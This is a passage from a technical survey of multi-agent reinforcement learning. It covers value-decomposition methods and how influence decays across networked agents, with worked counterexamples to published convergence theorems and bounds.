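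All of this analysis assumes a fixed payoff table. In longer tasks, the values of joint actions change as the team learns to handle the states they lead to, so an action that was rightly rejected early may later become the best. Jo, Lee and Han (2026) report in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods often converge to suboptimal policies when this happens. Their method learns several value functions to track alternative high-value actions and keeps trying them. It outperformed the methods they compared it with.

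### Whether unconstrained mixing corrects itself

Hu and colleagues propose the opposite: dropping the monotonic constraint and letting the mixing network combine the agents' values in any way. They accept that such a network can fit a payoff table perfectly and still violate IGM, but claim that training escapes these solutions if exploration is nearly greedy. They state in Theorem 3 that every perfect fit that violates IGM is an unstable saddle point, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

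This can't be true. The loss is

L = Σ μ(a) · (y(a) − Q_tot(a))²,

where y(a) is the true payoff and μ(a) is the probability that exploration picks a. No term can be negative, and a perfect fit makes them all zero. Every perfect fit is therefore a global minimum, whether it satisfies IGM or not, and a loss can't curve downward from its minimum.

A direct calculation confirms this. If the parameters move a small distance t away from a perfect fit, the error for joint action a is approximately t times the slope of Q_tot(a) in that direction, so the loss is approximately t² times a weighted sum of squared slopes. The exploration probabilities also change with the parameters, but this does not affect the t² term because they multiply squared errors that are already of order t². The proof of Theorem 3 instead gives a curvature proportional to −[y(g′) − y(g)], where g is the agents' current joint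 choice and g′ is the same choice with one agent switched to its part of the optimum.

That formula wouldn't prove the theorem even if it were correct. The proof assumes that y(g′) > y(g) whenever g isn't optimal. But in the 10/5/1 game, if the team is at the outcome worth 5 and one agent switches to its action in the best outcome, the payoff falls to −30. The assumption fails at every inferior equilibrium, where a team most needs help to escape.

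The same game provides a counterexample in which each agent assigns the values 0, 1 and 2 to its three actions, and the mixing function maps each pair of values to the correct payoff. Both agents prefer their third action, so the team earns 1. Q_tot is already correct for every joint action, so the error is zero whichever actions the agents explore. The parameters therefore don't change, and nearly greedy exploration can't correct the agents' preferences.

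The experiments still show that training often reaches good solutions. In the three-by-three game with a best payoff of 12, Hu and colleagues' unconstrained method learned every payoff correctly, and both agents ranked A first. It also succeeded in a second game, where the best joint action yields 12 and a safe action yields 10 whatever the teammate does. QMIX chose the safe action. Since no saddle points push training away from bad perfect fits, the good results must come from how training approaches a fit from its starting point, which Hu and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover.

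Their StarCraft II results depend on more than unconstrained mixing. In an appendix ablation, removing only the monotonic constraint from QMIX led to very poor performance on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the harder maps, which suggests that the constraint usually helps. The full method, which outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on that map and two others, also adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and replaces the maximum in the training target with the value of the joint action that the team actually took next.

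The second change addresses the fact that, without IGM, the learner can't find the maximum of Q_tot one agent at a time. The new target estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, including its exploration, rather than the value of the best policy, so the convergence theorem for fitted Q-iteration with the full IGM class doesn't apply to this method. Neither component alone consistently improved standard QMIX, so the advantage seems to come from the combination. On two other maps, the full method learned more slowly than QMIX and ended up no better.

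With unconstrained mixing, it makes sense to check the agents' choices against the learned Q_tot as well as against true returns. If any joint action has a higher Q_tot than the team's choice, IGM is violated. In the counterexample above, changing only one agent's action always lowers Q_tot from 1 to −30, so the check finds the violation only if it changes both agents' actions.

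## Measuring how fast influence fades across a network

In a road network or a power grid, every agent may eventually affect every other, so the dynamics don't separate and an agent's value can depend on the whole team. But each agent directly affects only its neighbours, and its effect on distant agents may be small enough to ignore. Syed and Bai's truncated dependency sets relied on this without a bound on the error, which would depend on how quickly influence fades with distance.

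### Networked dynamics and truncated values

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, place the agents on a graph. Each agent has its own state and action, and

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s_N₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | s_Nₙ, aₙ),

where s_Nᵢ holds the current states of agent i and its neighbours. In their epidemic example, a healthy person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours are infected. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, give the example of coupled oscillators, such as generators on an electrical grid, that each respond to their neighbours' phases.

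Agent i earns a reward between 0 and R_max that depends on its own state and action, and the team reward is the average of the agents' rewards. Policies are local, meaning each agent chooses its action based on its own state. Q_i is the expected discounted sum of agent i's rewards, and Q_tot is the average of the Q_i.

Q_i can still depend on every agent's state and action, but the exponential decay property limits the influence of distant agents. Agent i's κ-hop neighbourhood contains all agents within κ edges of it. If two joint state-action pairs agree on that neighbourhood, the property requires their values of Q_i to differ by at most cρ^(κ+1), with ρ below 1. Qu and colleagues require this for every agent, every κ and every local policy. Ren and colleagues define the property for one policy at a time, which is enough for evaluating that policy.

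A truncated Q-function omits the states and actions of agents outside the κ-hop neighbourhood, for example by fixing them at default values or averaging over them with any set of weights. Every value in such an average is within cρ^(κ+1) of the true Q-value, so the average is too.

### Influence travels one hop per step

Discounting alone guarantees the property, with ρ = γ and c = R_max/(1 − γ). To prove this, Qu and colleagues compare two starting points that agree within κ hops of agent i. Agent i's state after one step depends only on agents up to one hop away, its state after two steps on agents up to two hops away, and so on. Up to step κ, agent i's state and action therefore have the same distribution from both starting points, and the expected rewards cancel. From step κ + 1 onward, they can differ by at most R_max per step, so the total difference is at most

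R_max · (γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …) = R_max · γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose that, at each step, every agent on a line copies the state of the agent to its right, the last agent keeps its state, and agent 1 receives a reward of 1 whenever its state is 1. Changing every state more than κ hops from agent 1 from 0 to 1 then raises agent 1's value by exactly the bound.

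The proof requires local policies because a policy that uses a distant agent's state lets influence cross the network in a single step. Suppose agent i earns 1 for choosing action 1 and 0 otherwise, and its policy copies the fixed state, either 0 or 1, of an agent 100 hops away. Switching that state from 0 to 1 raises Q_i by γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9.

The guarantee still holds, but is weaker, when agents' policies use the states of other agents within a limited distance. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) proves that if policies use states up to κ_π hops away, influence spreads by at most κ_π + 1 hops per step, which gives ρ = γ^(1/(κ_π+1)). At γ = 0.9, letting agents see their direct neighbours raises the guaranteed ρ from 0.9 to about 0.95 and roughly doubles the radius needed for a given accuracy.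 *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) proves a decay property for constrained teams in which agents' policies depend on other agents.

### How large the neighbourhood has to be

Q_i can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ), so the error bound is at most 1% of that maximum once γ^(κ+1) is at most 0.01. The table gives the smallest radius κ that achieves this and the number of agents within it, on networks large enough to contain the whole neighbourhood. In the tree, every agent has four neighbours.

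| γ | Radius κ | Agents on a line | Agents on a square grid | Agents on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 85 | 1,457 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 25 | 313 | 1,062,881 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.95 | 89 | 179 | 16,021 | about 6 × 10⁴² |

A tabular truncated Q-function has one entry for every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. If each agent has two states and two actions, it has four state-action pairs, so the table has 4¹³, or about 67 million, entries for the 13 agents on the line at γ = 0.5, and about 10⁵¹ for the 85 agents on the grid. Ren and colleagues give the table's size as the number of pairs per agent to the power κ, which is 4,096 at κ = 6, but the exponent should be the number of agents in the neighbourhood.

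At γ = 0.95, the required radius is 89, but no two agents on a 10 × 10 grid are more than 18 hops apart. Truncating at the required accuracy therefore excludes no agents and saves nothing, even though the decay property holds. The largest radius that excludes any agent is 17, and the error bound there is still 40% of the largest possible value.

*Causality Meets Locality* (2025) notes that decay at rate γ holds for any discounted networked problem with bounded rewards. The exponential decay property is therefore little guide to whether truncation will help, which depends on c, ρ and how quickly neighbourhoods grow. In a fully connected team, for example, a one-hop neighbourhood includes every agent, whatever the discount factor.

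### Conditions for faster decay

Influence can fade faster than the discount factor γ alone implies if the effect of the agents' starting point dies out over time. Suppose that, from every starting point and under every local policy, the distribution of an agent's state and action after t steps is within c′μ^t of its long-run distribution in total variation, with μ below 1. The distributions from any two starting points are then at most 2c′μ^t apart, and Qu and colleagues show that influence decays at rate γμ.

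The constant c′ can depend on the size of the network. If the last agent in the copying line flips a coin at every step, agent 1's state no longer depends on the starting state after n steps. The mixing condition then holds for any μ between 0 and 1, but c′ must grow exponentially with n. The influence of an agent d hops away is still γ^d, so it decays no faster than before.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that can be checked one agent at a time. Let C_ij be the largest change, in total variation, that a change in agent j's state can cause in agent i's next-state distribution. For C_ii, agent i's influence on itself, both its state and its action may change. If C_i1 + … + C_in is at most ρ < 1 for every agent i, the two distributions in the proof are at most ρ^t apart at each step t after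 step κ. The decay rate is then γρ, with c = R_max/(1 − γρ).

In the epidemic example, suppose control measures are fixed, infected people recover with probability 0.5 per step, and each infected neighbour transmits the disease with probability β. A person's own state contributes 0.5 to the sum and each neighbour contributes β. On a square grid the sum is 0.5 + 4β, so the condition holds if β is below 0.125. At β = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the radius needed for 1% accuracy falls from 89 to 6, but a radius of 6 on a grid still includes 85 people. A radius of 1 would be enough only if the sum were below about 0.38.

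Any agent whose action can determine its next state has C_ii = 1 and fails the test. Agents with even a short memory can fail too. In the wireless network that Qu and colleagues simulated in their 2019 paper, a packet can wait two steps before it expires. An agent's next state records which packets are still waiting, so two different queues can lead to next states that never coincide, which makes C_ii = 1. No packet affects the queue after two steps, but the test measures influence over only one step.

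### Average reward

Communication and traffic networks run indefinitely, so their operators often care about the average reward per step. The Q-function for this objective is the undiscounted sum of the differences between expected rewards and the long-run average. Distant influence still arrives late, but without discounting the delay doesn't reduce it, so the guarantee of decay at rate γ no longer applies. The 2020 condition on summed influence gives decay at rate ρ here, with c = R_max/(1 − ρ). Zhang and colleagues, whose entropy bonus restored global convergence in the two-agent example, also rely on this condition for their average-reward results.

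Qu and colleagues argue that decay can't hold for all average-reward problems because these include graph colouring, which is NP-hard, but their example satisfies the decay property. In the example, agents draw colours from fixed distributions, and each earns 1 when its colour differs from all its neighbours' colours. The team can average 1 only if the graph has a proper colouring. Because the agents' choices ignore their states, the starting point stops mattering within a few steps, and Q_i depends only on agent i and its direct neighbours. The example shows that the best policy can be hard to find even when influence is local.

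Decay fails in a line of agents from the 2019 paper if the agents follow a certain policy. Each agent's state is 0 or 1. Agent 1 copies agent 2's state and earns a reward of 1 whenever its own state is 1. For each agent between the first and the last, action 0 leads to state 0, while action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 1 if the agent's right-hand neighbour is in state 1, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. The last agent's next state equals its action.

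If every agent always takes action 1, the agents in between pass on only a fifth of any change in their neighbour's state, and influence fades quickly. If each agent instead chooses the action that matches its current state, agent 1's long-run reward depends on the agent at the far end, however long the line is. When all agents start in state 1, they stay there and agent 1 always earns 1. If the last agent starts in state 0 instead, it stays there. Its neighbour drops to 0 after five steps on average and never recovers, and the change spreads from agent to agent until agent 1 earns nothing.

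The environment and the coefficients C_ij are the same in both cases. Because the coefficients are computed for the worst possible action, they can't be used to tell the policy that preserves locality from the one that destroys it.

### Combining the environment and the policy in one matrix

Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, separate the two sources of influence using three matrices:

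- **Eˢ** gives the largest change in agent j's next-state distribution when agent i's state changes and all actions stay fixed.
- **Eᵃ** gives the largest change in agent j's next-state distribution when agent k's action changes and all states stay fixed.
- **Π** gives the largest change in agent k's action probabilities when agent i's state changes.

A change in agent i's state can affect agent j directly through the environment, or indirectly by changing some agent's action. The matrix H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ adds the two effects. The proof compares two copies of the system, whose random draws are matched to agree as often as possible. If v lists the probability that each agent's state differs between the copies, those probabilities are at most Hv after one step and H^t v after t steps.

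Without discounting, the sum over all steps, I + H + H² + …, where I is the identity matrix, bounds the total influence on future rewards. This sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of H, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If the spectral radius is 1 or more, the bound does not rule out a disagreement that persists forever.

In the line of agents, let α be the change in an agent's probability of taking action 1 when its own state changes. Each diagonal entry of H is then α, except agent 1's, which is 0 because its action has no effect. H is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and its spectral radius is α. The radius is 0 if agents always take action 1, and it rises to 1 if they repeat their state as their action, in which case locality fails.

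Weak reactions to many agents can add up to the same result. In another example by Chakraborty and colleagues, a hub's action determines the next state of every other agent. Suppose there are ten other agents, and at each step the hub copies the state of one of them, chosen at random. The hub reacts to each agent with a strength of only 0.1, but the spectral radius is 10 × 0.1 = 1. After one step all ten agents are in the same state, and they stay there forever. If the hub flips a coin half of the time instead of copying, the spectral radius is 0.5 and the influence of the starting state halves at every step.

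Many learning algorithms use softmax policies, which choose higher-scoring actions more often, with a temperature τ that controls how random the choice is. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that each entry of Π is at most L/(2τ), where L is the most that a change in one agent's state can change any action's score. For the hub with ten other agents, a temperature above 5L guarantees a spectral radius below 1. A high temperature reduces reward by making actions more random, but lowering it makes the policy more reactive and can push the spectral radius above 1. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest training at a temperature that keeps the radius below 1, then lowering it in stages while enlarging the neighbourhood.

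Smoother policies can't make influence fade if the environment itself preserves it. For example, if two agents swap states at every step regardless of their actions, the spectral radius is 1 under every policy.

### What the spectral radius leaves out

The spectral radius of H is never larger than its largest row sum, and it can be much smaller. Suppose one person in the epidemic has nine contacts, none of whom has any other contacts, and β = 0.1. That person's row sum is 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the row-sum test fails. But influence still dies out, because the spectral radius is only 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8.

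A spectral radius below 1 doesn't guarantee that influence fades with distance. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate their condition with two agents, where agent 1 influences itself and agent 2 with strength 0.6, and agent 2 influences only itself, also with strength 0.6. The influence matrix has row sums of 0.6 and 1.2 and a spectral radius of 0.6. If we extend this pattern to a line in which each agent influences itself and the next one, the spectral radius stays at 0.6. But the bound on an agent's total influence on another agent d hops down the line is 2.5 × 1.5^d, which grows by half with every hop.

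Some systems behave this way. Suppose an agent's probability of being faulty at the next step is 1 if both it and its predecessor are faulty now, 0.6 if exactly one of them is, and 0 if neither is. All the influences are at most 0.6. The faulty agents form an unbroken stretch whose front advances with probability 0.6 per step and whose rear advances with probability 0.4, so the stretch tends to grow. A fault that starts at agent 1 has at least a 5/9 chance of reaching the end of the line, however long the line is.

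This doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds influence after t steps by a constant times λ^t, for any λ between the spectral radius and 1. The constant can depend on the number of agents, and here it grows exponentially. Row sums below 1 give a bound whose constant doesn't depend on the number of agents. For a large network that fails the row-sum test, one should therefore compute the summed influence at each distance as well as the spectral radius. The agents can calculate the first κ terms of the sum by exchanging messages with their neighbours in the graph of non-zero entries of H.

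With discounting, γH replaces H, so the test becomes whether γ times the spectral radius of H is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and a spectral radius of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that about 7 hops are enough for an error of 0.01, whereas discounting alone would require about 458. This estimate leaves out the constant, so it's reliable only if the constant is small.

### Estimating decay in a given system

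With a simulator that can start in any joint state, one can measure decay directly for a fixed policy. One starts two copies of the simulator in states that agree within κ hops of agent i and differ beyond that, runs both with the same random numbers, and averages the difference in agent i's discounted rewards. Repeating this for κ = 0, 1, 2 and so on shows how the difference shrinks. If its logarithm falls linearly with κ, the slope gives the logarithm of ρ.

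If the two copies share random numbers, agent i's trajectory is identical in both up to step κ, which removes most of the noise. With independent runs whose returns have a standard deviation of 2, estimating the difference in mean return with a standard error of 0.01 would take 80,000 runs of each copy.

Qu and colleagues calculated such differences exactly for randomly generated systems, on a line of ten agents and a 2 × 6 grid, with two states and three actions per agent. Across 100 random instances of the line, the difference fell exponentially with κ, and the grid gave a similar result. But they drew the policies and the pairs of starting points at random, while the decay property concerns the worst case. In a real system, it makes sense to try extreme starting points, such as a road network in which all distant roads are either empty or jammed. Even then, the largest difference found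 is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Influence matrices give an upper bound that holds for every starting point. If the local transition probabilities are known, calculating Eˢ and Eᵃ requires only one neighbourhood at a time. If the upper bound is close to the simulated differences, the two together determine the radius fairly well. A wide gap may mean that the matrices overestimate influence, as with the packet queue, or that the simulations missed the worst starting points.

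Estimating the matrices from logged data exaggerates influence, because each entry is the largest of many noisy differences. Suppose agents on a grid have two states, and each agent's next state is a fair coin flip, independent of all current states. With 2,500 observations of every combination of an agent's own state and its four neighbours' states, each estimated influence would average about 0.03, and each row would sum to about 0.15. With 100 observations per combination, the row sum would be about 0.7, so a system with no influence could look close to failing the test.

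Both the simulated differences and H apply only to the policy in use when they are computed. Policies often become less random during training, which tends to increase Π, so a radius that was large enough at the start may be too small by the end.

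## What agents that learn from their neighbourhood converge to

If influence fades with distance, an agent can estimate its value function from its own neighbourhood with a small error. How good the team's policy becomes depends on the algorithm that uses these estimates. The weakest convergence theorems guarantee only a small gradient, while the strongest guarantees a policy close to the best that agents could achieve if they all saw the whole network.

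### Scalable Actor Critic

In Scalable Actor Critic, the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, each agent's policy depends only on its own state. Training repeats four steps:

1. All agents follow their current policies for T steps.
2. At each step, agent i updates a table with one entry for every combination of states and actions in its κ-hop neighbourhood. It moves the entry for the previous step towards its reward plus γ times the entry for the current step.
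3. Agent i collects the estimates Q̂_j of all agents j within κ hops and computes Σ_t γ^t · (1/n) Σ_j Q̂_j(t) · ∇log π_i(a_i(t) | s_i(t)), an estimate of the gradient of the team's reward with respect to its own parameters.
4. It takes a small step in that direction.

Agents exchange information only within κ hops during training and need no communication afterwards. With κ = 0, they are independent learners.

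Step 3 leaves out the rewards of agents more than κ hops away. Including them would add nothing on average, because the truncated Q-functions of those agents don't involve agent i's action, and ∇log π_i averages to zero over that action. The only error comes from truncation. Each of the n Q-functions is off by at most cρ^(κ+1) and has weight 1/n, so the gradient error is at most cLρ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), where L is the largest possible length of ∇log π_i. If the decay comes from discounting alone, with γ = 0.9, L = 1 and rewards of at most 1, this bound falls below 0.1 only when κ is at least 65.

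Qu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy whose squared gradient length is of order ρ^(κ+1). They assume bounded rewards, smooth policies, the decay property and sufficient exploration. The exploration condition is demanding because it requires each combination of states and actions in a κ-hop neighbourhood to occur with probability at least σ after a fixed number of steps, under every policy and from every starting point. These probabilities add to 1, so σ can't exceed one over the number of combinations. On a grid where each agent has two states and two actions, that limit is about 1 in 1,000 for κ = 1 and 1 in 67 million for κ = 2.

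### Why a small gradient is weak evidence

A small gradient doesn't imply a good policy, even for one agent. Suppose an agent with a softmax policy chooses between two actions, and the better one earns 1 more but has a probability of only 0.001. The squared length of the gradient is about two millionths, but the agent's expected reward is almost 1 below the best possible.

With several agents, the inferior equilibria of coordination games are also stationary. Zhang and colleagues add an example in which a stationary point is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 always sees the same local state and chooses left or right. Agent 2 has no choices and is in state L, M or R, receiving a reward of 1 in L or R.

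| Agent 2's state | Next state if agent 1 plays left | Next state if agent 1 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

If agent 1 plays left half of the time, agent 2 spends a third of its time in each state and the team earns 2/3 per step. The gradient at this point is zero because playing left more often helps when agent 2 is in L and does equal harm when it is in R, and agent 1 can't tell these cases apart. Yet agent 1 could raise the reward to 10/13 by playing left a quarter of the time, and to 1 by always playing the same action.

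The stationary point is the worst policy, and a softmax policy with equal initial scores starts there. Training would not get stuck, because the reward rises in both directions and sampling noise would soon move the agent away. But the example shows that a zero gradient proves little about the quality of a policy.

### Counting the rewards of distant agents

If the team reward is the sum of the agents' rewards instead of their average, the bound on Scalable Actor Critic's gradient error is n times larger, where n is the number of agents. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* maximises the sum and avoids the factor n by counting the agents at each distance.

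If no agent has more than Δ neighbours, at most Δ(Δ − 1)^(r−1) agents are r hops away from agent i, and agent i's action changes the value of each by at most cρ^r. The total effect on agents beyond a given radius stays bounded as the network grows if (Δ − 1)ρ < 1. The paper calls this a graph-tail condition. The baseline decay rate is γ for policies that use only the agent's own state and √γ for policies that also use its neighbours' states. These rates meet the condition only for the following discount factors.

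| Largest degree Δ | ρ must be below | γ, policies that see only their own state | γ, policies that also see neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | any below 1 | any below 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | below 0.33 | below 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | below 0.11 | below 0.012 |

When (Δ − 1)ρ ≥ 1 at this baseline rate, the theorem needs faster decay, which the paper assumes rather than derives. A rule for choosing the radius needs the stronger condition Δρ < 1, which means ρ < 0.5 even on a line.

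On some networks, the sum over distant rewards is finite even without the condition. The count Δ(Δ − 1)^(r−1) is exact for a tree, but a square grid has only 4r agents r hops away, so the sum there is finite for every ρ below 1. It may still be large. At ρ = 0.9, the effects on all other agents can add up to 360c, and the total effect on agents beyond radius K falls below c only when K reaches 77.

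The algorithm handles continuous states by replacing each agent's table with a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and m random cosine functions. In each round, the agents fit the weights by least squares, exchange them within κ + κ_π hops, and take a gradient step. Here κ_π is the distance, in hops, over which an agent's policy uses other agents' states. The agents also need the relevant parts of shared samples from a somewhat larger neighbourhood. Each agent must know the dynamics and reward functions around it, and the noise must be Gaussian. The samples must be drawn independently from the current policy's discounted distribution of visited states, and each one requires restarting the simulator and running it for about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

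The resulting theorem bounds the average squared gradient per agent, adjusted for limits on the parameters, by ε plus a fixed error. For a given radius and m, the number of samples grows as 1/ε². The fixed error comes from omitting distant states and rewards and from using finitely many cosine functions. Increasing m reduces the error from the cosine functions but makes the weights harder to estimate. If the estimation problem worsens as slowly as possible, doubling m can multiply the number of samples in the bound by 16. To make the bound independent of network size, the paper also assumes that the interaction between two agents' policy parameters fades with distance, which doesn't follow from the decay of values.

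The experiments used nine agents on a line, with linear dynamics and γ = 0.95. The local method scored −2.728 per agent, compared with −2.725 for a centralised learner and −2.863 for independent learners. These results don't test the theorem, because the local method used a quadratic value function designed for this task, and its radius was smaller than the theorem allows. In a separate study of the cosine functions, the average discrepancy from a reference value function fell from 43% with 50 functions to 9% with 2,000, but the theorem's approximation guarantee needs more than 3,200.

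The task is also a weak test of locality. A line has the lowest degree of any large connected network, and the best linear policy that observes only direct neighbours earns −2.7134, compared with −2.7132 for one that observes everyone.

### Decay from signal attenuation

Wireless signals weaken with distance, so radio networks seem a natural application. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (Suttle, Sharma and Sadler, 2025) studies radars that choose their transmission power to detect a moving target. Each radar's reward is the strength of its own signal divided by the sum of noise and interference from other radars. Together, the radars either maximise total reward subject to regional limits on power, or minimise power subject to a minimum reward for each radar.

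Power doesn't affect how the radars or the target move, so interference affects only rewards. Under conditions that include fast mixing, Suttle and colleagues bound the effect of everything outside a radar's κ-hop neighbourhood on its Q-function by

M × (number of radars outside) / g²,

where M is a constant and g is a lower bound on the distance to any radar outside. The influence of one radar therefore falls with the square of distance rather than exponentially, and the bound grows with the size of the network.

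The suggested value of g for a grid with spacing R is κR. This is too large when κ is 3 or more, because a radar four hops away can be only 2.83R away diagonally. A safe choice is κR/√2. With this choice and κ = 10, a radar near the centre of a 100 × 100 grid has 9,779 radars outside its neighbourhood, and the bound is about 196M/R², compared with M/R² for a single outside radar at distance R.

This bound treats every outside radar as if it stood at the edge of the neighbourhood. Using the actual distances tightens the bound, but if all radars transmit equally, it still grows with the logarithm of the network's width. The number of radars at distance r grows in proportion to r, while the interference from each falls as 1/r², so each doubling of distance adds about the same amount of interference. If the radars stood on a line, or if interference fell as 1/r³, the total would stay bounded.

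The proof also wrongly treats the expected interference from nearby radars as independent of the states of distant ones, even though a radar's policy may use the states of all radars within κ hops. Suppose κ = 1 and three radars stand in a line, with the first two close together and the third at a distance of nearly R from the second. If the second transmits at full power only while the third is moving north, the third's state strongly affects the first radar's reward, however large R is. The bound does hold if the radars move independently and each policy uses only the radar's own state.

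At every step, radars within κ hops of each other exchange states, actions, value estimates, average power use and the Lagrange multipliers for the power limits. The bound on the full gradient error also assumes that a radar's policy has little effect on distant radars' average rewards, which Suttle and colleagues expect but don't prove. They leave convergence proofs and experiments to future work, so attenuation supports the local approximation but doesn't yet guarantee that the radars learn good policies.

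### Finite-sample rates for average reward

The average-reward algorithm of Zhang and colleagues learns from one uninterrupted run. At each step, agent i updates an estimate μ_i of its average reward and a linear value function Q̂_i of its k-hop neighbourhood, using the error

r_i − μ_i + Q̂_i(next step) − Q̂_i(current step).

Each agent then updates its policy using the sum of the value estimates of all agents within k hops. At each step, it must observe its neighbourhood's states and actions and receive one number from each of these agents.

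The analysis assumes that the state distribution settles quickly under every policy, that the value estimates stay bounded, and that the chosen features allow stable learning. It also uses the earlier condition that the influences on each agent sum to less than 1. The average squared gradient is then at most of order

learning error + ε_FA² + ρ^(2(k+1)),

where ε_FA is the error from using a limited set of features. The last term improves on the ρ^(κ+1) of Scalable Actor Critic. With ρ = 0.5 and a radius of 9, truncation contributes about 0.001 to the gradient's length instead of 0.03, ignoring constants.

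For fixed step sizes α for the policy and β for the value function, the learning error after T steps is of order 1/(αT) + 1/(βT) + α + β + α²/β², up to logarithms. With α = T^(−0.6) and β = T^(−0.4), the error is of order T^(−0.4), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many steps. With the decreasing step sizes that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the error of the best policy during training shrinks more slowly than T^(−0.25), so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps.

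They tested the effect of the radius on machines that can be healthy or faulty and choose at each step whether to undergo maintenance. The networks were lines of 8 to 64 machines and square grids of 9 to 64. Each run had 3,000 training steps, and the results combine three runs at each of four network sizes.

| Value function | Line, k = 1 | Line, k = 3 | Grid, k = 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 features | 0.676 | 0.392 | about 0.06 |
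| 64 features | about 0.676 | about 0.676 | about 0.676 |

The entries are rewards per machine. A larger neighbourhood made learning worse when there were too few features to describe it, and did not help when there were enough. Tables did badly everywhere, with rewards of at most 0.369 on lines and about 0.06 on grids. This is unsurprising because each machine has eight combinations of health, previous action and current action, so a table for five machines has 32,768 entries, over ten times the number of training steps.

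These tests don't show how well the method works under dense coupling, because no machine had more than four neighbours and a one-hop neighbourhood was enough to achieve the best reward. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiment, because each machine stores its previous action, which violates the condition on summed influence. Influence may still fade with distance in this experiment.

### What the entropy bonus guarantees

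Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the strong entropy bonus described earlier, this algorithm's final policies, rather than the best or average ones during training, converge to the optimum of reward plus bonus. The learning error is of order T^(−1/2) log T, so halving it takes a little over four times as many steps. The errors from features and truncation remain. This optimum is only the best among policies that use each agent's own state and give every action at least a minimum probability δ, so it may be well below what agents with more information could achieve.

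The bonus is ι times a weighted sum of the entropies of the agents' action choices in each local state. Its weight has to satisfy

ι · ω_min > L_J,

where ω_min is the smallest weight on any local state and L_J bounds the curvature of the reward as a function of the agents' action probabilities. Entropy curves downwards, so a large enough bonus outweighs any upward curvature of the reward and leaves a single peak. The weights for one agent add to 1, so with ten local states ι must be at least 10L_J.

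This can require far more randomness than necessary. In the earlier game with equilibria worth 2 and 1, a weight of 0.33 was enough, but L_J is at least 1.5. With ι = 1.5, each agent plays its part of the better equilibrium with probability 0.66 at the optimum, and the team earns 0.98, slightly less than the 1 it would earn at the inferior equilibrium.

The convergence rate also contains the factor δ²(ιω_min − L_J). With five actions per agent, δ can't exceed 0.2, so δ² is at most 0.04. A small δ slows learning and magnifies the remaining errors in the bound.

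### Localised policy iteration

The results so far compare a local policy, at best, with other local policies. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the best centralised policy, under which every agent sees the whole network's state but draws its action independently. The paper lets each agent use the states within κ hops and proves that the gap between the best such policy and the centralised optimum shrinks polynomially in κ. Its algorithm, localised policy iteration, finds a policy close to the optimum by alternately estimating the current policy's local Q-functions and shifting each agent's policy towards actions with higher estimated value.

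Besides a local value function, this result needs policies that respond gradually to changes in value, so the objective includes an entropy bonus with weight τ. Suppose an agent's two best actions differ in value by 0.001, and a change in a distant agent's state reverses their order. An agent that always takes the better action would switch completely, and its neighbours might switch in response. With τ = 0.1, a softmax policy would change the probability of each action by only 0.005.

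Zhang and colleagues define a class of policies whose dependence on other agents fades polynomially with distance. The central step of their proof shows that evaluating and improving a policy in this class gives another policy in the class. Repeated improvement leads to the optimum, so the optimal policy is also in the class, and ignoring distant states reduces performance only slightly. The actual algorithm adds errors from truncation and finite samples, which the proof bounds separately.

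Polynomial decay suits such an argument because it keeps its form when influences combine. Suppose that on a line agent i responds to agent k, which in turn responds to agent j, d hops from i. If each response fades as ρ^distance, the paths through the d + 1 choices of k from i to j add up to (d + 1)ρ^d. Assuming slightly slower decay would absorb the extra factor, but it would return in the next round. If responses instead fade as 1/(1 + distance)², the combined influence is at most about 18/(1 + d)² for every d, which is the same form of decay with a larger constant.

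The constant must not accumulate from round to round either. To prevent this, regularity conditions require interactions between agents to be weak enough, and responses smooth enough, that an improved policy is no more sensitive to distant agents than the bound allows. The model also requires finite local states and actions, bounded rewards and the same networked dynamics as before, and the evaluation method must meet an accuracy condition. Zhang and colleagues simulated a process spreading over a network in which the best policy depends on the global state. The algorithm performed well even outside the parameter range their theory suggests.

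Polynomial decay can require a large neighbourhood. The radius needed for a gap of ε is polynomial in 1/ε, and the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of joint states and actions in the largest neighbourhood. If the gap at radius κ were 1/κ, a gap of 0.1 would take a radius of 10. With four state-action pairs per agent, the 21 agents within that radius on a line have about 4 trillion joint combinations, and the 221 agents within it on a grid have about 10¹³³.

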